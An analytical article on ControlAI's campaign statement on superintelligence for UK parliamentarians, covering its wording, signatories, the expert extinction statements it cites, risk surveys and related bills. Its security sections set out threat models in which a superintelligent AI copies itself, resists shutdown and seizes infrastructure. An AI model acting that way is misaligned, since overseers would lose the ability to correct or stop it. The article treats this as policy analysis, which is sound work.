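# The wording of ControlAI's statement on superintelligence for UK parliamentarians

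## The text and how parliamentarians were asked to sign it

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. Since late 2024, its staff have asked members of the UK's legislatures to sign a four-sentence "campaign statement" about the danger of such systems and the need for regulation. By 5 May 2026, 125 had agreed.

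The statement is part of ControlAI's campaign for national laws that prohibit superintelligence and international agreements modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons, as Andrea Miotti explains in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). The organisation aims to meet everyone in the democratic process who could act, tell them about the risk of extinction and ask them to address it. It has fewer than 15 staff. Miotti treats its work in Britain as the proof of concept for similar work in the United States, Canada and Germany.

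In the UK, ControlAI approaches MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. MPs are elected to the House of Commons, and peers sit in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the Parliament at Westminster. The three devolved legislatures (the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd in Wales and the Northern Ireland Assembly) are elected bodies that each make law for one part of the UK on subjects that Westminster has handed over. Their members have no vote on bills at Westminster.

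The "promise" in the campaign statement comes from Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election. A manifesto pledge carries political weight, but no court will enforce it. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It is a private member's bill, which is one introduced by an MP or peer outside the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, as lawyers point out in Pinsent Masons' article on Sobel's bill, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

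### The four sentences

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is 77 words long. In order, its sentences are these:

1. Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
2. Specialised AI, with science and medicine as the examples, helps to "boost growth, innovation, and public services".
3. "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security."
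4. The UK can have the benefits of AI and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

ControlAI prints the statement's sentences as three short paragraphs, with sentences 2 and 3 together in the middle one. No "but" or "however" joins those two, so readers must infer the contrast between good specialised AI and dangerous superintelligent AI. The word "extinction" appears once, in sentence 1, where supporters report what other people have said. "Superintelligent" also appears once, in sentence 3, without a definition. Sentence 4, on regulation, refers instead to "the most powerful AI systems".

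The statement does not mention a ban, although ControlAI wants one. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the organisation's work with UK parliamentarians, describes the statement as a way to raise awareness and gather a coalition first. Once parliamentarians understood the problem better, the conversations could move on to the case for prohibition.

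### Dates and versions

The accounts differ on when the outreach began. García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September 2024 and the systematic ones to November. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, dates the start to December 2024, and its chart of signatories begins in January 2025. These small differences affect any claim about speed. By the assessment's count, ControlAI reached 125 names in sixteen months, but counted from September 2024 it would be twenty.

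The public launch came on 6 February 2025, through an exclusive in TIME magazine. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that 16 lawmakers from both major parties had signed. The article mainly covered a YouGov poll for ControlAI, conducted online with 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January. In the poll, 87% backed a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. A ban on AI that can escape its environment had 75% support, and a ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful had 63%. Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

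ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 71% supported a licensing regime and 74% wanted the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to become a regulator. The institute tests models but cannot compel companies to do anything. YouGov weighted the sample to represent UK adults. The poll is decent evidence that the public likes the idea of strict rules, though a campaign group commissioned it. The published results concern policies rather than the four sentences of the campaign statement, so they are not evidence about the statement itself.

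Perrigo's TIME article quoted only sentences 2 to 4, adding "[by contrast]" to sentence 3 to make the contrast explicit. BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* has the same three sentences with the same bracketed words, but its writer was working from TIME, so it is not independent evidence. From those two reports alone, one might suspect that sentence 1, the line about extinction, was not in the statement in February 2025 and that ControlAI added it later.

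García Martínez's recollections, however, suggest that sentence 1 was in the original text. When ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they warned that nobody would sign anything "with the word extinction in it", and the word appears only in sentence 1. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), García Martínez already described supporters as acknowledging a concern about extinction and recalled the same early warnings about strong wording. Both accounts come from ControlAI and were written after the launch. Still, the most likely explanation is that sentence 1 was there from the start and TIME left it out. The other three sentences, as Perrigo quoted them in February 2025, match the 2026 copies word for word, apart from the bracketed addition and some punctuation.

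### Who has signed

García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because an early signer had no colleagues to point to. The number then rose steadily with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and García Martínez describes the growth as non-linear. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the total passed 100 in the second week of December 2025. ControlAI called the group the first coalition of its kind in the world. On 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures.

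These totals do not show growth speeding up after the hundredth name. ControlAI gained more than eight supporters a month between the launch and mid-December 2025, and about five a month over the following five months. Later counts are too rounded to measure growth after that. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave "more than 125" at the end of July, and *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's newer website, gave "over 125" in August. A running total may also include people who have since left their seats, because Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125.

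ControlAI lists its supporters without party labels. A copy of the list from May 2026 has 120 different names (one MP appears twice): 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. The MPs divide as follows by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

| Party at the 2024 election | MPs on the list | MPs the party won in 2024 |
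|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green Party | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

ControlAI usually describes the statement's support as cross-party, which is accurate. In the Commons, it is supported by a small share of MPs in the large parties and nearly all MPs in some of the small ones. Only four of the 44 MPs who support it were elected as Conservatives or Liberal Democrats. The peers who support it have more experience of government, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. Two bishops also support it.

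*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September 2026 asking him to back Sobel's bill. This letter was separate from the statement and made a more specific request. Its signatories are not a subset of the 125, and the two figures should not be added together.

### The briefing and the request

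ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians cold, followed up when they got no reply, and offered a 45-minute briefing, which two of them usually gave. By May 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

Advisers open a briefing by reading out the 2023 extinction statement, the one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety that sentence 1 paraphrases. They then hand over the list of people who signed it, which includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez explains that an adviser who simply said that AI poses an extinction risk would be asked "How so?" and would have to prove it alone, without the standing to do so. After showing the list, the adviser explains that such people are worried because developers train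 these systems on data rather than program their behaviour line by line, and so understand little of what goes on inside them. Advisers also use press cuttings and the YouGov figures to help show that the public cares.

ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to support its campaign statement in public. It publishes supporters' names and photographs on its website, and any MP or peer can also sign by email, without a meeting. It seeks public support because its strategy is to make the risk common knowledge before pressing for particular laws. García Martínez calls a public stance a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue and wants others to know it. The request also gives parliamentarians something to do about the risk. One interrupted an explanation to ask what could be done, and García Martínez has since brought up the next steps earlier in the conversation.

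ControlAI makes the same request of every party. García Martínez, posting on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), says the one natural difference is that ControlAI tells Labour politicians that they made a commitment and should deliver on it, and tells everyone else that the government made the commitment.

Most of the parliamentarians in these meetings were new to the subject. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of those in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks. Miotti writes that lawmakers often first hear of the risk in the meeting and leave as supporters. This may be a sign that the case persuades people once they hear it. It also means that many signed after one conversation with one side, although several MPs said that they hear the other side often enough from technology companies. Lobbying figures support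 the MPs' account for ministers, as lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings on the industry's side between late 2024 and late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

ControlAI has explained its use of "extinction" better than its other word choices. García Martínez admits that there are "happier, more palatable messages" and at times believed that the critics were right and the text would not work. ControlAI kept the word because leading experts describe the danger that way, and García Martínez did not want to alter their message. Another reason was that a handful of discouraging reactions was too small a sample to justify giving up a core point. The closest ControlAI has come to explaining sentence 4 is Miotti's remark to Perrigo at the launch that Britain could have "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" of the most powerful models without the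 broad rules of the EU's AI Act. ControlAI has not said why it chose "compromise national and global security" over another description of the harm.

### How often a briefing produces a signature

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers briefed had then supported the campaign. Miotti reported that the share was about one in two by January 2026. According to the Effective Altruism Forum assessment, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, across more than 160 meetings.

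The paper declares a conflict of interest. Its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI was also able to comment on the draft. It supplied the data on the campaign, and no outside party has checked the figure.

The rate also excludes everyone who signed without a meeting or before one began, and that group must be large. If each of the 160 meetings had been a first briefing of one unconvinced politician, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 supporters, some 47 short of 125. The assessment attributes only five to ten supporters to emails from constituents. Introductions by colleagues probably account for many of the rest, though the assessment does not break the total down. Politicians who accept a briefing from a group called ControlAI are also presumably more open to its message than those who ignore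 the invitation, so the rate would probably be lower if ControlAI briefed all the remaining MPs.

The paper also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 192 MPs and 54 peers. The paper rates the two requests as equally demanding, which seems generous to ControlAI because Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, while ControlAI's endorse four general sentences.

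The staffers who predicted that nobody would sign a text about extinction were wrong. However, no published source separates the wording's effect on sign-ups from that of the briefing, the staff's persistence or the example of colleagues. ControlAI has not reported trying a second version on a comparable group, and the sign-up figures do not show whether a milder text would have drawn more or fewer names.

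## The appeal to expert statements on extinction

ControlAI took the extinction wording in sentence 1 from the 2023 extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. That statement, shown on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page, is one sentence of 22 words. ControlAI kept the first twelve words, without quotation marks, and cut the last ten.

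| | 2023 extinction statement | Sentence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The signatories themselves | "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies have stated that" |
| Claim | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | The same twelve words |
| Comparison | "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | None |

Cutting the comparison weakens the claim. Governments call many things global priorities, and the comparison showed roughly how high this one should rank. ControlAI also left out the original statement's name and date, so parliamentarians can't tell from the text that the experts made it in May 2023.

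In the preamble to its statement, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. ControlAI's statement has a similar purpose among lawmakers.

### The laureates, the scientists and the company heads

All three of ControlAI's labels are accurate, although they overlap. ControlAI's campaign page, *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, names two Nobel laureates among the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Both signed more than a year before winning their prizes in 2024, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. Both won for work on AI, so they are insiders rather than eminent outsiders who looked at the field and became worried. Hassabis also runs Google DeepMind, so he belongs to all three groups.

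The scientists are the strongest group of signatories. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center's staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The most prominent absentee was Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He had shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio.

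The most important signatories among the company heads are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis. Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller firms Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed. No leader of Meta had signed at the launch. The phrase "CEOs of leading AI companies" is therefore true of several leading companies but not all.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had more than 350 signatories at its launch. A 2024 copy of the statement lists two members of the House of Lords among the signatories, Lord Fairfax of Cameron and Lord Strathcarron. Both later supported ControlAI's campaign statement, so its first sentence describes a statement they had signed themselves.

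### What a supporter endorses

Read strictly, sentence 1 commits a supporter only to the claim that certain people said a certain thing, which is true and which anyone can check. A parliamentarian who thinks Hinton and Altman are wrong could still sign it honestly, just as an atheist can agree that bishops have said God exists.

The experts' statement is a claim about priorities. It implies that there is some risk of extinction, but it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen.

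The strict reading probably understates what supporters believe, though. People do not usually open a call for regulation with other people's warnings unless they think the warnings are a reason to regulate. It is fair to infer that supporters think the experts' view should influence policy, but not that they themselves believe AI may cause human extinction.

ControlAI describes its supporters as having gone further. In November 2025, it announced that Lord Goldsmith had become the 90th politician to back the statement, "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". Its newsletter that month, as advertised on social media, said that UK lawmakers ["acknowledge the AI extinction threat"]. People can only acknowledge something that is real, so by using this verb ControlAI both asserts that the threat exists and says that its supporters believe in it. García Martínez's earlier description,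 that they acknowledge a concern about extinction, is closer to what they signed.

Some supporters do hold the stronger view. Lord Browne, in a comment on ControlAI's homepage, wrote that the risks of superintelligent AI could be "catastrophic—even existential". A signature alone does not show whether supporters who have made no such comment hold that view. In *Our Campaign*, ControlAI wrote more directly that successful attempts to build superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species", but it did not ask parliamentarians to sign that wording.

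### How ControlAI words the warning elsewhere

ControlAI has put the experts' warning differently for other audiences.

| Text | What the experts have "stated" or "warned" |
|---|---|
| Campaign statement for UK parliamentarians | That reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| Open statement for the public | That AI "threatens human extinction" |
| Version for German politicians | That AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" |

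ControlAI's open statement presents the 2023 text, a claim about what the world should work on, as a claim about what AI threatens to do. This is a loose summary of the text, but it is defensible as a summary of some signatories' views, because they have made the second claim on other occasions.

The German version has a bigger problem, which is that the experts' warning in it equates two risks. The signatories of the 2023 statement said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. "Alongside" does not mean "equal to", and even equal priority would not imply equal risk, because priority also depends on how much people can do about a danger and how much money and effort that would take. ControlAI seems to have adapted the German version from a text for Canadian politicians, because a line about protecting Germans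 is followed by one about what Canada should negotiate.

Two risks can deserve equal priority even if one is ten times as large as the other. Suppose the expected death toll from nuclear war is ten times that from AI, but so few people work on AI risk that each pound spent there removes ten times as large a share of the danger. A pound then saves as many lives in either field. The German wording is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the chance that nuclear war would end humanity or to how bad nuclear war would be overall.

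This reading predates ControlAI's use of it. The Center for AI Safety had already described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release, and Roose wrote "on a par with" the same day. But the signatories signed the sentence, not the headline. ControlAI avoided the mistake in the UK text by cutting the comparison, so sentence 1 is the most faithful of the three versions.

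### Why rely on experts, and why not

Legislators cannot check the science behind most of what they vote on, from vaccines to reactors, so it is sensible for them to ask people who can. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace's defence of the organisation's surveys of AI researchers, gives two more reasons to do so. First, some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, which matters because people had often assumed that none did, and that would have been reassuring. Second, every policy, including waiting, is a bet on a guess about the future, and well-informed people's guesses are often better than those politicians make without noticing. Grace does not think the guesses are reliable forecasts, and would rather they prompted urgent analysis than direct action on the exact numbers. The appeal to experts is a good argument for taking the warning seriously, but a weaker one for any particular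 law.

Critics have objected to the company heads in particular. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social harms of AI, complained that some of those warning about AI had put billions into the companies building it. Firms gain when the public thinks their products are immensely powerful, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* notes that they sometimes exaggerate what those products can do. Defenders usually reply that many signatories have nothing to sell. Hinton had announced his resignation from Google by the time he signed, as MediaPost's *OpenAI CEO, Others Back Warning Of Advanced AI 'Extinction' Risk* reported, and Bengio is a professor. This reply works for the scientists but does little for the company heads, who gave up almost nothing by signing and committed themselves to nothing. Even if a cautious reader ignored the company heads, sentence 1 would lose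 little of its force.

Another criticism, set out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to labour rights. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued at the launch that governments must deal with present harms and also prepare for future ones. The criticism is about how politicians should spend their time, so the experts could be right about extinction even if the criticism is valid.

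Selection is the most serious difficulty. A list of signatories shows how many people agreed but not how many would have refused. This selection effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The questions and dates differed somewhat, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

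### Surveys and forecasts

The best evidence on researchers in general is the survey behind that 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025, two years after collecting them. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 answered. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

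The response rate was 15%, so critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that it paid participants, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

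These figures support sentence 1 fairly well. They do not show that most researchers expect a catastrophe, and the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. But most people would call a 5% chance of either a priority, and the respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should be prioritized more than it was.

There is no consensus on the size of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates, including 20% from Bengio, 10 to 20% from Hinton and 10 to 25% from Amodei, but warns that they are hard to compare because people rarely give a time frame and mean different things by "doom". LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99%. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about such differences for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found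 that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn about them. The AI Impacts result for researchers who had given the subject little thought is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first explanation.

Skill in building AI is also different from skill in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues themselves caution. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that included "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 1%, against 6% among specialists in the various risks. Nobody has a track record on questions that take decades to resolve, so it is hard to know which group to trust.

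More recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same kinds of people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. So these experts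 would rank AI at least beside nuclear war if progress is fast. These are not estimates of extinction risk, however, because a disaster could meet the threshold and leave billions alive.

### The October 2025 call for a prohibition

Many of the same scientists have since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which goes much further than making extinction risk a priority. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched this public call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The prohibition would stay until most scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Extinction appears only in the introduction, as the last in a list of concerns that starts with economic obsolescence.

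Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call for a prohibition. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, including the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Daron Acemoğlu, so this time some of the laureates came from outside AI. By July 2026 the call had 71,390 signatures. Most came from the general public, and the total measures support for a policy rather than expert opinion about a risk.

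Russell defended the call with the same kind of appeal as ControlAI, describing superintelligence as a technology that "according to its developers" has a significant chance of causing extinction. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI companies but had not expected them to sign, because competition made them feel unable to stop. Hardin's announcement lists none of them as signatories. ControlAI can cite company heads in sentence 1 because the 2023 statement required them only to agree that a risk mattered, not to take any particular action.

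## Specialised AI, superintelligent AI and the threat to security

Supporters report other people's warnings in sentence 1, then claim for themselves in sentences 2 and 3 that specialised AI brings benefits and that superintelligent AI would endanger security. These two claims let a parliamentarian back AI in hospitals and laboratories while opposing superintelligence. This makes the statement easier to sign, since few politicians want to look hostile to a technology that may help to cure cancer.

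TIME's reporter made the contrast explicit in February 2025 by inserting "[by contrast]". Sobel drew the same contrast when he introduced his bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons reported him as saying that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligent AI was different because it would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. He attributed benefits to AI more broadly than the campaign statement does, since it credits only specialised AI with them.

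### The models in between

Many of the most important AI systems are neither specialised nor superintelligent. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can draft letters, help plan experiments and look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Sentences 2 and 3 do not cover such models, so one supporter may think them as welcome as medical AI while another thinks them nearly as dangerous as superintelligence.

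MPs often have these models in mind when they discuss AI and security. In a debate on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), the Labour MP Melanie Ward said that Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the US government had just barred anyone outside the country from using two newer Anthropic models. In a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed drew the same contrast as the campaign statement. He praised medicines designed by AI, then described a large cyber-attack that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. The attackers had used Claude, a general-purpose model.

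AI can damage security well before anyone builds superintelligence. Specialised AI is not always safe either, because a program that predicts which molecules are toxic, so that people can avoid them, can also help someone find a poison. The statement's omission of today's frontier models probably helps ControlAI to recruit, since people who disagree about those models can all sign. As a result, readers cannot tell from a signature what a supporter would do with them.

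### What sentence 3 claims

"Would compromise" is strong wording, because the claim's only condition is that someone builds superintelligent AI. It makes no exception for a system that its developers have learned to control, so a politician who thinks a well-controlled superintelligence could strengthen Britain's defences has reason not to sign. The scientists who called for a prohibition in October 2025 were more careful, because they left room for lifting it.

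In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel described himself as one of more than 125 parliamentarians "recognising superintelligence as a global and national security threat". A threat may not come about, so his paraphrase is weaker than the sentence he signed and easier to defend.

The campaign statement does not explain how the harm would happen, but Sobel offered an explanation in his September speech. His premise was that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. In his account, such a system could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Inside a British data centre, it would be a "rogue power" under no one's command, able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations.

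In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron made the point about shutdown by citing the film *Ex Machina*, in which the AI does not let anyone switch it off (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted the government to go further than sentence 3 and publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction.

Sobel's account is missing a step, because a system can be out of control without being hostile. The usual argument for that step is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody can switch it off and if it has more money, computers and influence. It would then come into conflict with a government that tried to stop it, even if it had no wish to harm anyone. People who reject that argument can accept that superintelligent AI would be hard to control and still doubt that it would attack the power grid.

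Supporters also compare the danger with nuclear weapons. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and Lord Browne has compared it with nuclear war. These comparisons convey how bad the outcome might be, but don't explain how it would come about. They may also understate how hard it would be to prevent. Governments have avoided nuclear war partly through deterrence, which works on people with something to lose, and it is unclear how anyone would deter an AI.

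### The case against the security framing

Government spokespeople have made the main British case against treating superintelligence as a threat in itself. In a debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, the government said that the UK's resilience and strategic advantage depend on being competitive in AI. It argued that it matters who builds the models and the infrastructure, so ministers were putting more than £500 million into a unit that helps British AI start-ups. On this view, the danger is that other countries will have powerful AI and Britain will depend on them.

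A few days later Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong answered for the government that there was "considerable debate" about it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said some experts believed that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with a significant impact on the economy and national security. An impact can be good or bad, so Leong accepted that superintelligence mattered to security without accepting sentence 3.

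Sobel's "rogue power" is an answer to the argument from competitiveness. A lead in AI helps against a rival country that controls its own systems, but doesn't protect against a system that nobody controls, which would endanger the country that built it first. The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can learn to control superintelligent AI before they build it. If they can, the government has the better argument and sentence 3 is too strong. Nobody has a reliable method yet, which is a good reason to treat superintelligence as a threat, but not to conclude that every such system would compromise security.

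Another objection is that British law can do little about a technology developed mostly abroad. A peer quoted by Westminster Brief pointed out that AI research can take place "in effect, anywhere", so regulation would have to be global. ControlAI agrees, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

### An earlier attempt: the "kill switch" amendment

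Before introducing his bill, Sobel tried to amend a government cyber security bill to give ministers emergency powers over AI. New clause 12 (NC12), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have allowed regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them. It had 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment.

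On 2 June 2026 Sobel told MPs that the power would cover AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). NC12 suits cyber-attacks much better than the development of superintelligence. A minister could act only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise a computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The system also had to be available to many people in the UK or to essential services. A superintelligent system still inside a laboratory would probably have met neither condition.

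NC12 mentions superintelligent AI only in its list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament. Ministers would have had to consider AI that "can autonomously compromise national security", escape human control and destabilise international relations. This group included systems "described as" superintelligent. The wording resembles sentence 3, with "can" in place of "would". NC12 gives superintelligent AI as an example of a wider class and does not include it in the list of defined terms, so ControlAI misread the amendment when it announced that NC12 defined superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in any law.

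Sobel did not push NC12 to a vote when the Commons debated it on 16 June. The minister replied that the government's bill already let ministers give orders to regulated organisations if a compromise of their networks, "or the threat of it", put national security at risk. Ministers could, for instance, order an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. This was a fair answer on timing, since ministers could act on a threat, earlier than NC12 would have allowed, but it was weaker on superintelligence because the power still concerns network security and not what a developer chooses to build. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones then proposed similar shutdown powers in the Lords.

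### How the Superintelligence Bill defines its subject

ControlAI wrote the Superintelligence Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's draft is titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Pinsent Masons uses the same name. Stan, who links to Parliament's page on the bill, calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which is probably Parliament's title for it. The definition Pinsent Masons quotes matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word.

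Section 3 of the draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage UK security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 takes a different approach (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

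| Text | What makes an AI system superintelligent |
|---|---|
| Campaign statement | No definition |
| NC12 | No definition, but an example of AI that can compromise national security and escape oversight |
| Superintelligence Bill (UK) | It can seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading human authorities |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (US) | It exceeds human cognitive ability, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

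If we put the British definition into sentence 3, the sentence means roughly that AI systems that can seriously damage the UK's security would compromise national security. That is true by definition, at least if "compromise" means "put at risk". The definition does not mention global security, but a system that could defeat the British armed forces would presumably worry other countries too. Sceptics cannot sensibly reject the claim in this form, so they have to argue that no one can build such a system, or that no one can recognise it in advance.

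The definition also doesn't match the contrast between specialised and superintelligent AI in sentences 2 and 3. A program built only for cyber-attacks would count as superintelligent in law if it could do enough damage while evading the intelligence services, although most people would call it specialised AI. A system far cleverer than any human would fall outside the definition if it could not get around the authorities.

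### Recognising superintelligence before it exists

A definition based on what a system could do to the state is hard to apply in advance, because no company will test whether its new model can defeat the army. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks capabilities that would test the limits of human control, as a minister told peers in the exchange on Westminster Brief, but this tracking can only give warning signs.

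ControlAI deals with this by regulating "precursors" to superintelligence. It starts with computing power, whose major suppliers would have to record their customers. It then lists four skills that ministers must treat as signs that superintelligence is near:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing high-risk technologies such as biological weapons

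The skills count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. ControlAI's draft would also prohibit work on AI that carries out AI research with substantial autonomy, since such systems could bring about superintelligence sooner.

These rules also cover the general-purpose models missing from the campaign statement. Under section 7, work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A company that trained a frontier model to find and exploit software flaws autonomously could therefore commit a serious offence, even if it wanted to help banks repair those flaws. The rules could also affect some specialised AI, because a biology model may become able to design dangerous organisms.

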